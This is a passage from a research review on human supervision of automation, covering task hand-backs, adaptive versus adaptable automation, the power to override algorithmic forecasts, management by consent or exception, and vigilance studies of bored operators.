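| 9 | 11.5 | 12 | 13.3 |

With the more reliable computer, the hand-back lets through 2.7 extra faults in ten minutes and then reduces the number of missed faults by about 0.5 in each ten minutes that follow. Making up the loss would take 50 minutes, even if the improvement did not fade. With the less reliable computer, the hand-back reduces the number of missed faults immediately.

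Routine hand-backs are therefore hardest to justify for very reliable machines, whose operators also get the least practice. But the calculation treats all faults as equal, and a hand-back could still be worthwhile if it prepares the operator for one disastrous failure. A designer could also reduce the loss by having the computer correct any fault the operator leaves alone for several seconds.

### Choosing the moment

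Handing a task back to the operator adds work, so it can do harm if the operator is already busy. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested this in a study published in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1998). Twenty-four pilots flew a simulation in which steering was difficult for the first 20 minutes, easy for the next 20 and difficult for the last 20, like a take-off, cruise and landing. A computer monitored the engines but sometimes missed a fault.

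Eight pilots took back engine monitoring for ten minutes during the easy period and had an altitude hold to help them steer during the difficult ones. Another eight had to monitor the engines when they were busiest and got help with steering when they needed it least. The last eight had neither change. The first group did best on all three tasks, reported the lowest workload and caught the most automation failures. They kept this advantage in the last 20 minutes, when the computer was monitoring the engines again. The pilots with the badly timed changes did no better than those with no changes.

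This is good evidence against badly timed changes but weaker evidence for the hand-back itself, because the successful group also had help with steering in the last 20 minutes, which would have freed attention for the engines. Separating the two effects would have required a fourth group with a well-timed hand-back and no help with steering.

The same account describes an experiment by Hilburn and colleagues with air traffic controllers, who used an aid for planning aircraft descents. Physiological measures indicated that the controllers' workload was lower when the aid was available only in heavy traffic than when it was always available. Having to attend to the aid may have added to their work.

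### Switching every ten minutes

Frequent switching is another way to keep the operator involved. In a 1991 study, Parasuraman and colleagues had eighteen young adults work for ten minutes under manual control, ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes under manual control again. Each participant completed this cycle four times over two days, six with the joystick task automated, six with the gauges and six with the fuel pumps. Six others never had automation and did an unrelated task in the middle ten minutes.

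Automating one task improved performance on the other two by about 12 per cent on average. Joystick errors fell by 16 per cent, for example, and people responded to gauge faults 19 per cent faster. The benefit was statistically reliable only in the first half-hour session. After that, people got better at doing all three tasks by hand but not much better at working with the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the training was partly responsible, because participants had practised only manual control before the experiment.

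Taking the task back did no detectable harm. Performance after the automated period was about 4 per cent better on average than before it, probably because of practice. The share of gauge faults that people caught fell from 86 to 83 per cent, but that change is too small to distinguish from chance in a study of this size. Ten minutes is also far too short to test Bainbridge's worry that skills fade over years.

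Participants did not watch the automated task closely, even though they had just been doing it by hand. Each automated period contained four small irregularities, such as a slow drift of the marker away from its target and back. Participants had to count these silently and sometimes report the count afterwards. They reported 50 per cent of the irregularities in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the gauge task and 25 per cent in the fuel task.

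These figures are rough, because a person could reach the right total by guessing. The reported share also rose from about 30 to nearly 60 per cent over the four sessions, probably because people learned to expect the question. The study had no group whose automation stayed on throughout, so it does not show whether switching made people watch more closely. It does show that a person can take over after ten minutes of automation and perform well, despite having overlooked much of what the machine did.

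### Who decides on the switch

In the experiments so far, a timetable or a computer moved the tasks. Engineers call automation adaptive if the system decides when tasks move between person and machine, and adaptable if the person decides. An adaptive system can move tasks in response to an event such as the appearance of a hostile aircraft, a drop in the operator's performance, physiological signs of strain, or a model's prediction that she is about to be overloaded.

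Hilburn and colleagues noted in Morrison's report that designers commonly assumed, with little or no evidence, that people should control the switch. They used the joystick task to compare two conditions. In some sessions, participants called on the automation whenever they wanted, and it then steered for two minutes. In others, a computer made the switches, copying the timing another participant had chosen. The number and timing of the switches were therefore the same in both conditions, which differed only in whether participants chose when to switch.

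Switching slightly worsened overall performance in both conditions, but less when participants controlled it themselves. Sessions had between 3 and 10 switches in 20 minutes, and performance was worse in those with more. Frequent switching may have disrupted people's work, or people who were struggling may have switched more often. Hilburn and colleagues had done only a preliminary analysis, so the size of the advantage of participant control is uncertain.

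Asking for the operator's consent seems to help even when the computer initiates the change. In *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) had 40 novices direct simulated air traffic while monitoring a gauge. When their performance on the gauge indicated a change in workload, the computer either suggested a change in the automation or imposed one. During automated periods, people handled the traffic better if the computer had suggested the change. Clamann had expected the extra work of answering suggestions to hurt performance when the automation was helping with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this.

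Other results give less support for letting operators choose the level of automation. In one experiment, 36 people ran a simulated process plant for four hours. Those who set the level themselves performed about as well as those whose system changed it in response to events or to the operator's performance. The people who chose the level managed the plant more actively and felt more confident. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in performance.

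The evidence on workload is also mixed. In the process plant, people reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety when their performance triggered the change in automation than when they made the choice themselves or events triggered it. In 2012, Kidwell, Calhoun and colleagues compared adaptive and adaptable automation for supervising several unmanned vehicles and found the opposite, with a higher workload for operators who set the level themselves. Both results are plausible, because it takes effort to decide when to switch and also to work under a system that steps in whenever your performance slips.

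Monitoring matters most for oversight, but few of these comparisons measured it. Kidwell and colleagues found that operators who chose the level of automation were better at noticing changes on their displays, despite the extra work. In an experiment reported by Hilburn and colleagues, when participants' monitoring slipped, some had to take the gauges back and others could refuse. Early results showed better monitoring after a turn at the gauges, but no clear advantage from being able to refuse. Gloria Calhoun argued for leaving the choice to people in a 2022 review, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. Her case is reasonable on performance and confidence, but there is still little evidence that choice improves monitoring.

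In Scerbo and Mouloua's proceedings, Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo describe an experiment in which 64 students planned trips with a talking computer partner, which was really a hidden experimenter. The partner took over whenever a student did nothing for 30 seconds. Students with a strong desire for control scored no better or worse than the others and found the partner just as helpful, though a designer might expect such people to do badly when a machine takes over. They may have seen the computer as a tool rather than a rival, or the trip-planning may have mattered too little to them.

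### Operators who seldom use the choice

Operators often leave the level of automation unchanged. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) combined five experiments in which 154 people ran a simulated work environment with up to six levels of automation. About 95 per cent clearly preferred one level.

In a related experiment with 40 people, most rarely changed the level of automation. They tended to settle on one that did most of the work but left the decisions to them. When the automation was completely reliable, they became complacent even though they could change its level, which shows that freedom to reassign the work is not enough to prevent complacency. Because everyone had this freedom, the experiment can't show whether they would have watched the automation even less without it.

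Keeping to one level of automation can be sensible if switching takes effort and that level suits most conditions. The worry is that the operator will keep to it when conditions change. Harris, Hancock and Arthur found signs of this in an experiment in Morrison's report. During two 20-minute periods of a 100-minute session, participants could press a button to hand the joystick task to the computer. On average, they let the computer do the task for less than five minutes in the earlier period and less than three in the later one, although this drop could have been due to chance.

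Who used the automation most also changed, which was more worrying. In the earlier period, the people who managed the fuel worst used the automation most. By the later period, errors in the fuel task had more than doubled, and the people doing worst used the automation very little. Harris and colleagues blamed fatigue, which participants reported in questionnaires, although a flicker test of fatigue showed no change. If fatigue also makes operators slow to take a task back from a machine, they are least likely to use an override switch late in a shift, when their attention is probably at its worst.

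People may also choose the wrong level of automation. In an experiment reported in *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), some people chose among four levels of automation while looking and listening for targets, and others worked at a fixed level. Those with a fixed level performed better. People with better control of their attention preferred less automation, which suggests that they chose according to their abilities. Even so, how much control people wanted did not reliably indicate how much they needed.

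Asking operators to decide on the level of automation may help. In *Explicit control of adaptive automation under different levels of environmental stress* (2011), 60 people ran the process plant in noisy and quiet conditions. Some changed the level of automation whenever they liked, some received prompts to consider a change, and others had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of the noise, partly because people used more automation when it was noisy. Those who had to choose did marginally better than the others. A forced choice at least makes the operator think about a setting she might otherwise leave unchanged for hours.

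### Calling plays

Operators may also switch rarely because their only options are to do a whole task by hand or to hand all of it to the automation. In *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007), Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed a more flexible way to delegate, modeled on a sports team's playbook. A captain who calls a play doesn't have to tell each player where to run, because the team has learned the play and can adapt it to what the opponents do.

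An operator of several robots could similarly call a play such as "patrol this boundary". The software breaks the play into smaller tasks, assigns them to robots and plans the routes. She can leave all of that to the software, or specify which robots to use or which areas to avoid. She can also direct one robot by hand while the others carry on with the play. This lets her take back part of a task, whereas the switch on a simple console would return all of it.

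Miller and Parasuraman used this design to explain a trade-off among workload, unpredictability and competence, which is how well person and machine together handle the full range of situations. To handle more situations well, somebody has to decide what to do in each of them. This raises the operator's workload if she decides, or makes the machine's behaviour harder for her to predict if it decides.

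If a system takes over the fuel pumps whenever it judges the operator to be overloaded, it saves her a decision, but she has to keep track of which tasks are hers. If she makes the switch herself, she knows who has the pumps but has one more decision to make. The extra work can weaken monitoring by leaving less time for it, and unpredictability can weaken it by making the machine harder to check. A playbook is meant to ease this trade-off between workload and unpredictability by letting the operator give a complicated instruction in a few words. The trade-off is a way of thinking about designs and does not predict how much workload a given gain in competence will add.

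Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested a simple playbook in 2005 with RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. One person commanded up to eight robots against a team of the same size. In one experiment, being able to call plays helped people win more often and more quickly when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In another, people did best when they could both call plays and steer robots by hand, although their workload rose slightly, as the trade-off would lead one to expect.

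Another experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how much detail operators could specify and whether they could command robots individually or in groups. Flexible interfaces were better with four robots but not with eight, probably because operators then had too little time to use the extra options.

RoboFlag is good evidence that flexible delegation can improve performance in a fast game, but a poor guide to long periods of supervision, because players have an opponent to beat and little time to get bored. Winning also depends on giving good orders, whereas an operator who monitors reliable automation may have no orders to give for hours and still have to notice a silent failure.

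### From the laboratory to real control rooms

O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed adaptive automation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by reading the published studies, consulting specialists and visiting a nuclear plant designer that was developing such systems. They concluded that adaptive automation generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that it also helped operators recognize failures and recover from them. Systems worked better when they followed rules of etiquette like those of a human crew, such as those for handling interruptions.

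O'Hara and Higgins reach more favourable conclusions than the mixed results on who should control changes in automation might suggest. These findings are compatible, because most of the benefit could come from changing the amount of automation at the right time, whoever makes the change. O'Hara and Higgins also found few detailed guidelines for designers and listed the need for working systems among the research priorities. Regulators therefore have little operating experience to check the laboratory results against.

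Airline pilots already use adaptable automation. Pilots interviewed about their work said they choose the level of automation strategically, to reduce risk, after considering the situation and the crew's competence. They appear to choose more deliberately than the people in the process-plant experiments. Pilots have years of training and colleagues to consult, and the distinct phases of a flight give them reasons to switch.

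None of these experiments quite tests whether being able to take a task back keeps people monitoring the automation. A test would have to give two groups the same imperfect automation and let only one group switch it off. Hilburn's comparison comes close, because the task moved between person and automation at the same times whether or not participants had the choice, but the automation never failed, so the experiment couldn't measure missed failures. In the 1996 experiment the automation did fail, but participants could not choose when they got the gauges back.

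People in the hand-back experiments had several chances to catch a failure every ten minutes, and monitoring the gauges themselves gave them fresh practice at recognizing faults. If a machine fails once in several months, ten minutes of manual control will almost certainly include no faults, so the operator will learn only what normal operation is like.

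## Experiments on the power to override

Two research teams have given people the same machine forecasts but let only some people change them. Other researchers have varied the form of the power to override, or given everyone the final say and varied the quality of the machine.

Nearly all of these experiments measure single decisions. The participant sees a case and the machine's answer on a screen, accepts or changes the answer, and moves to the next case. Sessions are short, and participants rarely have to notice a failure without a prompt. The results are therefore good evidence about whether people will use a machine and how well they correct it, but poor evidence about whether they keep watching it for hours. Evidence from workplaces is also scarce. Mosene, Burmeister and colleagues (2025) noted that there is little empirical understanding of the real-world conditions that affect decisions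 when a person is "in the loop".

### Letting people change a forecast

Statistical formulas usually forecast better than people, but people often abandon a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even when their own mistakes are larger. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect formula more readily if they had some control over it.

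In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked in a standardized maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and the participants knew that its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

Most participants had to choose beforehand between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32 per cent chose the model, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could make changes also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model.

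The amount of control made little difference to whether people chose the model. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with about 70 per cent when they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. A change of 2 percentiles barely reduces an average error of 17.5, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. They seem to have valued some control more than the ability to correct large errors. An organisation could therefore get its staff to accept a machine by letting them make changes too small to fix its mistakes.

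People also choose another person's forecasts more often when they can change them. In a related experiment, letting people change forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent.

The third experiment, with 818 people online, had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could change them, some by up to 10 percentiles and some as much as they liked. For the second round, everyone could choose a method. Of those who had been able to make changes, 30 per cent gave up the power to override and left the forecasts entirely to the model, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not.

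People who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round made none of their own, which complicates the result. As Dietvorst and colleagues point out, they got no feedback on their own performance and so may have overrated it. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that the power to override will by itself make people more wary of a machine.

### Changes that make the forecast worse

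The second round also gives a rough comparison of the methods, because Dietvorst and colleagues measured the errors of the people who chose each one.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
| The model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.2 |
| The model's forecasts, changed by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| The model's forecasts, changed freely | 20.3 |
| The person's own forecasts | 24.5 |

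The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. People chose their own methods, so the four groups may have differed in other ways. But people were randomly assigned the option of making either limited or unlimited changes, and those with the limited option did better overall.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same forecasting task to test whether people improve a machine's answers when free to change them. The 292 participants were mostly students in Zurich. Before each block of five forecasts, they chose whether to receive estimates from an algorithm or from another person, knowing the two sources were equally accurate on average. The estimates were in fact almost identical. For 108 participants, the estimate became their answer, while the other 184 could change it.

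People chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its estimates, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change them. But being able to change the estimates raised the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, an increase of only about 3 per cent that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

How people used the power to override is more worrying than the small loss of accuracy. They changed 63 per cent of the estimates, although they had no information about the students that the algorithm lacked. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes such well-meant but harmful corrections to people's need to contribute. People also did not focus on the worst errors. They changed 60 per cent of the estimates that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64 per cent of the others, and they made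 smaller changes to the worst estimates.

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". Their data don't quite support this, because a large error in this task may not be visible to the person checking the forecast. If a student with an unpromising profile does brilliantly in the test, every sensible forecast based on that profile will be far off. A fair test would need mistakes that a careful person could spot. Participants also got no feedback on their accuracy during the task, so they could not learn that their changes did not help.

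The two teams' results agree better than their conclusions suggest, because the teams compared the power to make changes with different alternatives. The earlier experiments mainly compared it with people forecasting by themselves, which was worse than using the model with changes. The Zurich experiment compared it with accepting the estimate as it was, which was slightly better than changing it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same in the first round of their third experiment, where people who could change the forecasts freely made larger errors than those who had to accept them.

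Letting staff adjust a good algorithm may therefore help an employer if they would otherwise ignore it, but may reduce accuracy if the algorithm would otherwise decide alone. Adjustments can still improve accuracy if staff know something that the algorithm does not. Dietvorst and colleagues cite forecasting research in which large adjustments sometimes did so for this reason.

### Approving or vetoing the machine's plan

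In 2002, Ruff and colleagues compared three ways for one person to control several drones searching for targets in a simulation: manual control, management by consent (the operator approves each action) and management by exception (the automation acts unless the operator vetoes). Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under the other two. In another drone simulation, operators using management by exception showed signs of automation bias.

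In the spacecraft experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, operators checked diagnoses more carefully when the machine would act unless they vetoed it. Workload could explain the difference. An operator with one repair to consider before a deadline has good reason to use the time for checking, but an operator with several drones may have several deadlines at once and miss some.

Management by exception also leaves the supervisor to decide when to step in. An air traffic controller who intervenes early may block a plan that would have worked, while one who waits for better evidence has less time to fix the problem. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with controllers, pilots and dispatchers. They prepared the participants for a proposed system in which aircraft would choose their flight paths more freely and controllers would manage only the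 exceptions.

Management by consent avoids the problem of timing because nothing happens until the person agrees, but it protects against a bad action only if the person understands what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a different conflict. Either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

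The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to reject or stop what the automation proposed. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, especially when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

With some flight computers, a pilot can approve more than they have in mind. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that when a pilot enters a different landing runway, these computers delete the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent. This makes sense if the new runway means approaching from the opposite direction, but if it is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet the restrictions. Pilots tend to check the readings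 they expect to change, so a pilot who has asked only for a new runway has little reason to look at the altitudes.

Olson also describes a 1999 simulator study of a system that automatically loaded air traffic control's instructions into the aircraft's computers. Pilots with this system were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the one they were already at. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they were slow to intervene or did the wrong thing, such as troubleshooting an autopilot they assumed was faulty. They had the authority to stop the climb but did not understand why it was happening.

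In Olson (1999), *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral study of the same problem, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to pilots' poor detection of such conflicts. Perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation also understood it less well and so could not tell when it was about to do something odd. The finding suggests that simply making people more suspicious of a machine may not help them supervise it.

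Pilots who notice a problem may still struggle to replace the machine's plan with a better one. In a survey that Olson cites, more than 75 per cent of the difficulties pilots reported in overriding automation came from reprogramming it rather than from taking manual control. An "off" switch alone addresses only the less common difficulty. People who approve AI agents' commands face similar problems in understanding and correcting them.

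### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A person with the final say may put less effort into a decision if the machine's advice is good, as the economic model of authority predicted. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters, hired through a freelance website at their usual hourly rates. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against a test score.

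The recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI tools. One tool gave the right recommendation for about 75 per cent of applicants and another for about 85 per cent. The third, an artificial benchmark, was almost always right because it used the true scores. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and received feedback during 12 practice applications. The other 32 applications counted towards a bonus of up to $20. In the table, the figure for each tool is the average for recruiters without one plus the tool's estimated effect. The figures exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

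| AI tool | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8.1 | 72% |
| About 75% accurate | 30 | 8.7 | 75% |
| About 85% accurate | 19 | 8.2 | 74% |
| Almost always right | 19 | 8.1 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 per cent tool, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to reveal more information about the applicant. Recruiters with the weaker tool may have spent the extra time reading more carefully, or trying to reconcile the tool's recommendation with their own opinion.

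Recruiters with the better tool were not faster than those without AI by a statistically significant margin. On this measure, poor advice increased effort more than good advice reduced it. This does not fit the simple version of the economic model, in which a person works hardest with no machine to fall back on. Judging doubtful advice may be an extra task that the model leaves out.

Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion is that recruiters made better assessments with the worse AI. The shares of correct decisions in the two groups differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The conclusion rests on a second measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the worse AI averaged about 7.4 and those with the better one about 7.2, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the analysis. Dell'Acqua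 had registered both measures in advance, but a borderline result on one of them is weak support for deliberately choosing a worse AI.

The economist Jason Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the difference in accuracy, but he is more confident that the difference in time would hold up. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) notes that the instructions gave different accuracy figures for the two tools and also differed in tone. They described one tool as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the other as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. Any of these differences could have affected how the recruiters worked.

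The extra time that recruiters spent with the weaker tool fell from about 12 seconds per application in the first half of the scored task to about 8 in the second, while their accuracy barely changed. At these speeds, however, the whole scored task took only about 10 to 16 minutes, so the experiment provides only a little evidence about change over time. In 2026 the HBS AI Institute at Harvard presented the experiment as relevant to AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But the recruiters had to make every decision, so they could not stop supervising the way someone can with an agent working in the background. They also all had the final say, so the experiment shows how people respond to better or worse advice but not the effect of having the power to override.

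### When wrong overrides cancel the right ones

Supervisors can fail to override a machine when they should, or override it when it was right. Research on oversight often concentrates on the first error, of which there are many examples. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged defendants with the help of what they believed was an AI system, and its incorrect advice affected their judgements. Olson mentions another experiment, in which pilots often accepted risky routes from a planning aid that did not account for where dangerous weather was heading.

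The recruiters show how much accuracy people can lose by making the opposite mistake. As Collins points out, those with the 85 per cent tool would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, but they were right only 74 per cent of the time. To lose 11 points, they must have reversed at least 11 correct recommendations in every 100, plus another for each mistake they corrected. With the tool that was almost always right, recruiters still got about 15 decisions in 100 wrong, nearly all by overruling good advice. Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay more attention.

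A supervisor can be fairly good at spotting a machine's mistakes and still not improve overall accuracy. Suppose a machine makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. If the supervisor reverses 6 of the 10 wrong decisions and 6 of the 90 right ones, 90 are still correct, although she caught 60 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overruled fewer than 7 per cent of the correct decisions.

The table shows what happens if she works in exactly the same way with better and worse machines.

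| Machine's correct decisions, out of 100 | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she reverses | Final correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 12 | 5.3 | 86.7 |
| 90 | 6 | 6 | 90 |
| 95 | 3 | 6.3 | 91.7 |
| 99 | 0.6 | 6.6 | 93 |

The final result improves with the machine, but her contribution changes from a gain of almost 7 decisions to a loss of 6. In general, let a be the share of decisions the machine gets right, r the share of its mistakes that the supervisor reverses, and w the share of its correct decisions that she reverses. She improves accuracy only if:

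r/w > a/(1 − a)

If a machine is right 90 per cent of the time, a person overseeing it improves accuracy only if she is more than 9 times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one. If the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. Few people in these experiments came close to the lower ratio. In the Zurich experiment, participants were slightly less likely to change the worst estimates than the better ones.

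This calculation treats an uncorrected mistake and a needless override as equally harmful, which is reasonable for forecasts but wrong for many other tasks. If an uncorrected mistake does 20 times as much harm, the supervisor in the example is worth having even with the 99 per cent machine, because she prevents 12 units of harm per 100 decisions and causes 6.6. An employer therefore needs to know how many of the machine's mistakes people catch, how often they override it wrongly, and how much harm each kind of error does.

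Limiting how far people can change a forecast is one way to reduce the damage from wrong overrides. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and they stayed closer to the model. The limit would block a large correction when the model was badly wrong, so it suits routine forecasts made by people who have no information beyond what the model uses. It would be no use to a control-room operator who needs to shut down a pump completely.

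## Long simulations of boredom and low workload

A control-room operator may have little to do for a whole shift. Psychologists call this underload, and it is nearly the opposite of the busy conditions in which they first measured complacency. People in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly all of the computer's failures when they had only the gauges to watch, but the computer missed at least two faults every ten minutes, so the result doesn't show how well an operator would watch through a quiet shift. When hours pass between events, people with no other work tend to find some, or keep looking at the screen without taking much in.

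### Watching for rare events

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed more echoes the longer they were on watch. He had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, one a second, and press a key when it made a double step. In a two-hour session, they missed about 15 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in each half-hour after that. Most of the vigilance decrement therefore came early, so limiting watches to two hours would have done little to prevent it.

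People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. At that rate, someone who always answers "nothing there" is right 99 per cent of the time, so people are tempted to give up each search too soon. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, cites the complaint that most vigilance experiments contain far more events than real work does. If so, these experiments probably overstate how well people catch rare signals.

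Psychologists disagree about why detection falls. On one view, the task is too dull to hold anyone's attention, so arousal drops and the mind wanders. In 2008, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued instead that watching is hard and stressful mental work. Hart describes a study that fits their view, in which blood flow in the brain slowed steadily as people kept watch, as though they were using up mental resources faster than they could replace them. But blood flow might also slow if people stopped trying. The dispute matters in practice because giving operators more to do would help if they are bored, but would add to their load if they are tired and need rest.

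In *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS)*, Wohleber and colleagues (2019) had 131 people supervise several simulated drones for two hours. The work was light, and included telling signals apart and counting symbols with help from automation. Accuracy fell over time on the more demanding of the two tasks, especially for people with less reliable automation. This slightly favours the view that watching is hard work, because boredom alone should have hurt the easier task at least as much. People also relied less on the automation for the demanding task over time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency should produce.

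Wohleber and colleagues also describe a disagreement about whether the decrement occurs outside laboratories. Peter Hancock attributed it to typical laboratory displays, which bore people and make them feel they have no control. Warm's group thought that better displays would not remove the problem, because automation increasingly turns operators into monitors. If Hancock is right, people who can step in whenever they like should find it easier to keep watching. A group at MIT studied people who had that freedom for four hours.

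### Four hours with four unmanned vehicles

Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) reported the experiment in a journal article, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*. Hart's thesis describes the same design in more detail, so the two almost certainly describe one experiment, and their agreement does not count as a replication.

Each participant supervised a boat, a small plane and two helicopters, one of them armed, that searched a map for targets. Software planned the routes and prompted participants to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Participants also had to identify each target the vehicles found and approve any attack. They could add search areas or ask for a new plan whenever they wanted. Hart made the vehicles so slow that they took almost an hour to cross the map, and released only one new target each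 hour.

Thirty-nine people took part, three to a room, but software failures left usable data from only 30. Their average age was 23, and 43 per cent had military experience. Each received $125, and the best performer also got a $250 gift card. They could talk, eat, read, and use their phones or the internet, and they knew cameras were recording them.

The required tasks took less than 2 per cent of the session, about four and a half minutes. On average, people were busy for 11 per cent of it, about 27 minutes, and this hardly varied with how often the software prompted them. They created most of this work themselves by adding searches and changing plans.

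Hart used the videos to classify what people were doing. They spent 34 per cent of the time watching or using the display and doing nothing else, and 22 per cent looking at it while they ate, stretched or chatted. They looked away from it for the other 44 per cent, and spent most of that time on phones, homework, email and books. The share of time they spent only on the display fell during the first three hours and then levelled off.

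Being able to step in at any moment therefore did not keep these people watching. The experiment cannot show whether they would have watched even less without that ability, because everyone had it.

Busier operators found and destroyed targets sooner, partly because they sent vehicles to places the software had not chosen, but the software tracked known targets less well. Hart estimates that an operator who was busy for 15 per cent of the session instead of 5 per cent had targets under surveillance for about 6 percentage points less of the time. Hart suggests that repeated changes of plan interrupted the automatic tracking. People who paid more attention to the display had slightly better tracking, so for tracking it was best to watch closely and not intervene. These are correlations among 30 people, but they show how a bored operator able to intervene can do harm when nothing is wrong.

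The reaction times are harder to interpret. According to the abstract of the 2013 article, they "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did people's ability to keep their attention on the task. Read literally, this means people responded faster while paying less attention, perhaps because they had practised. The wording could also mean that their responses got worse, and Hart's thesis gives no hourly reaction times to check this against. Hart does report slower responses among people who spent more time on required tasks, but people who work slowly will spend longer on those tasks anyway, so the correlation is little evidence about the effect of workload.

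### Distracted operators who did well

The best performer was a 19-year-old student who gave the display her full attention for 75 per cent of the session. The runner-up did almost as well with much less time at full attention. The table gives Hart's figures for some of the eight best performers and for all participants.

| Operator | Watching only | Watching while doing something else | Not watching |
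|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2nd | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3rd | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 6th | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7th | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

The runner-up spent about two hours arguing about politics with a woman in the room, often with his back to the screen, but he turned round to check on his vehicles about 42 times an hour. According to the 2013 article, he was distracted for almost a third of the session and scored only 1 per cent below the winner. The woman looked at a project on her laptop whenever he turned to his screen, and did not finish among the top eight.

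He was sampling, in the sense used in the models of ideal supervision, and he looked often enough for the job. The job also suited sampling because a window opened on the display when a vehicle found a target, and new messages came with a tone. The scores depended mainly on how quickly people found and dealt with targets, not on whether they noticed a silent failure. Someone glancing at the display every 90 seconds would see an open window but might not notice that a sensor had stuck.

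MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reported that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction. The experiment does not establish that, because everyone had distractions available. The top eight performers spent an average of 41 per cent of the time not watching, close to the 44 per cent for the whole group, which is about what one would expect if distraction made little difference. Hart's results for destroying hostile targets weakly suggest the opposite of the reported benefit. The people who did best at this task were distracted for 41 per cent of the session, and those who did worst for 56 per cent.

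Hart also compared the experiment with an earlier one in which people used the same software for ten busy minutes. The long, quiet sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of the participants in the quiet sessions destroyed every hostile target, which nobody managed in the busy sessions, but five destroyed none. This differs from the pattern engineers often assume, in which performance is best at a moderate workload and falls off on either side. They take that idea from the Yerkes-Dodson law of 1908, which concerned arousal.

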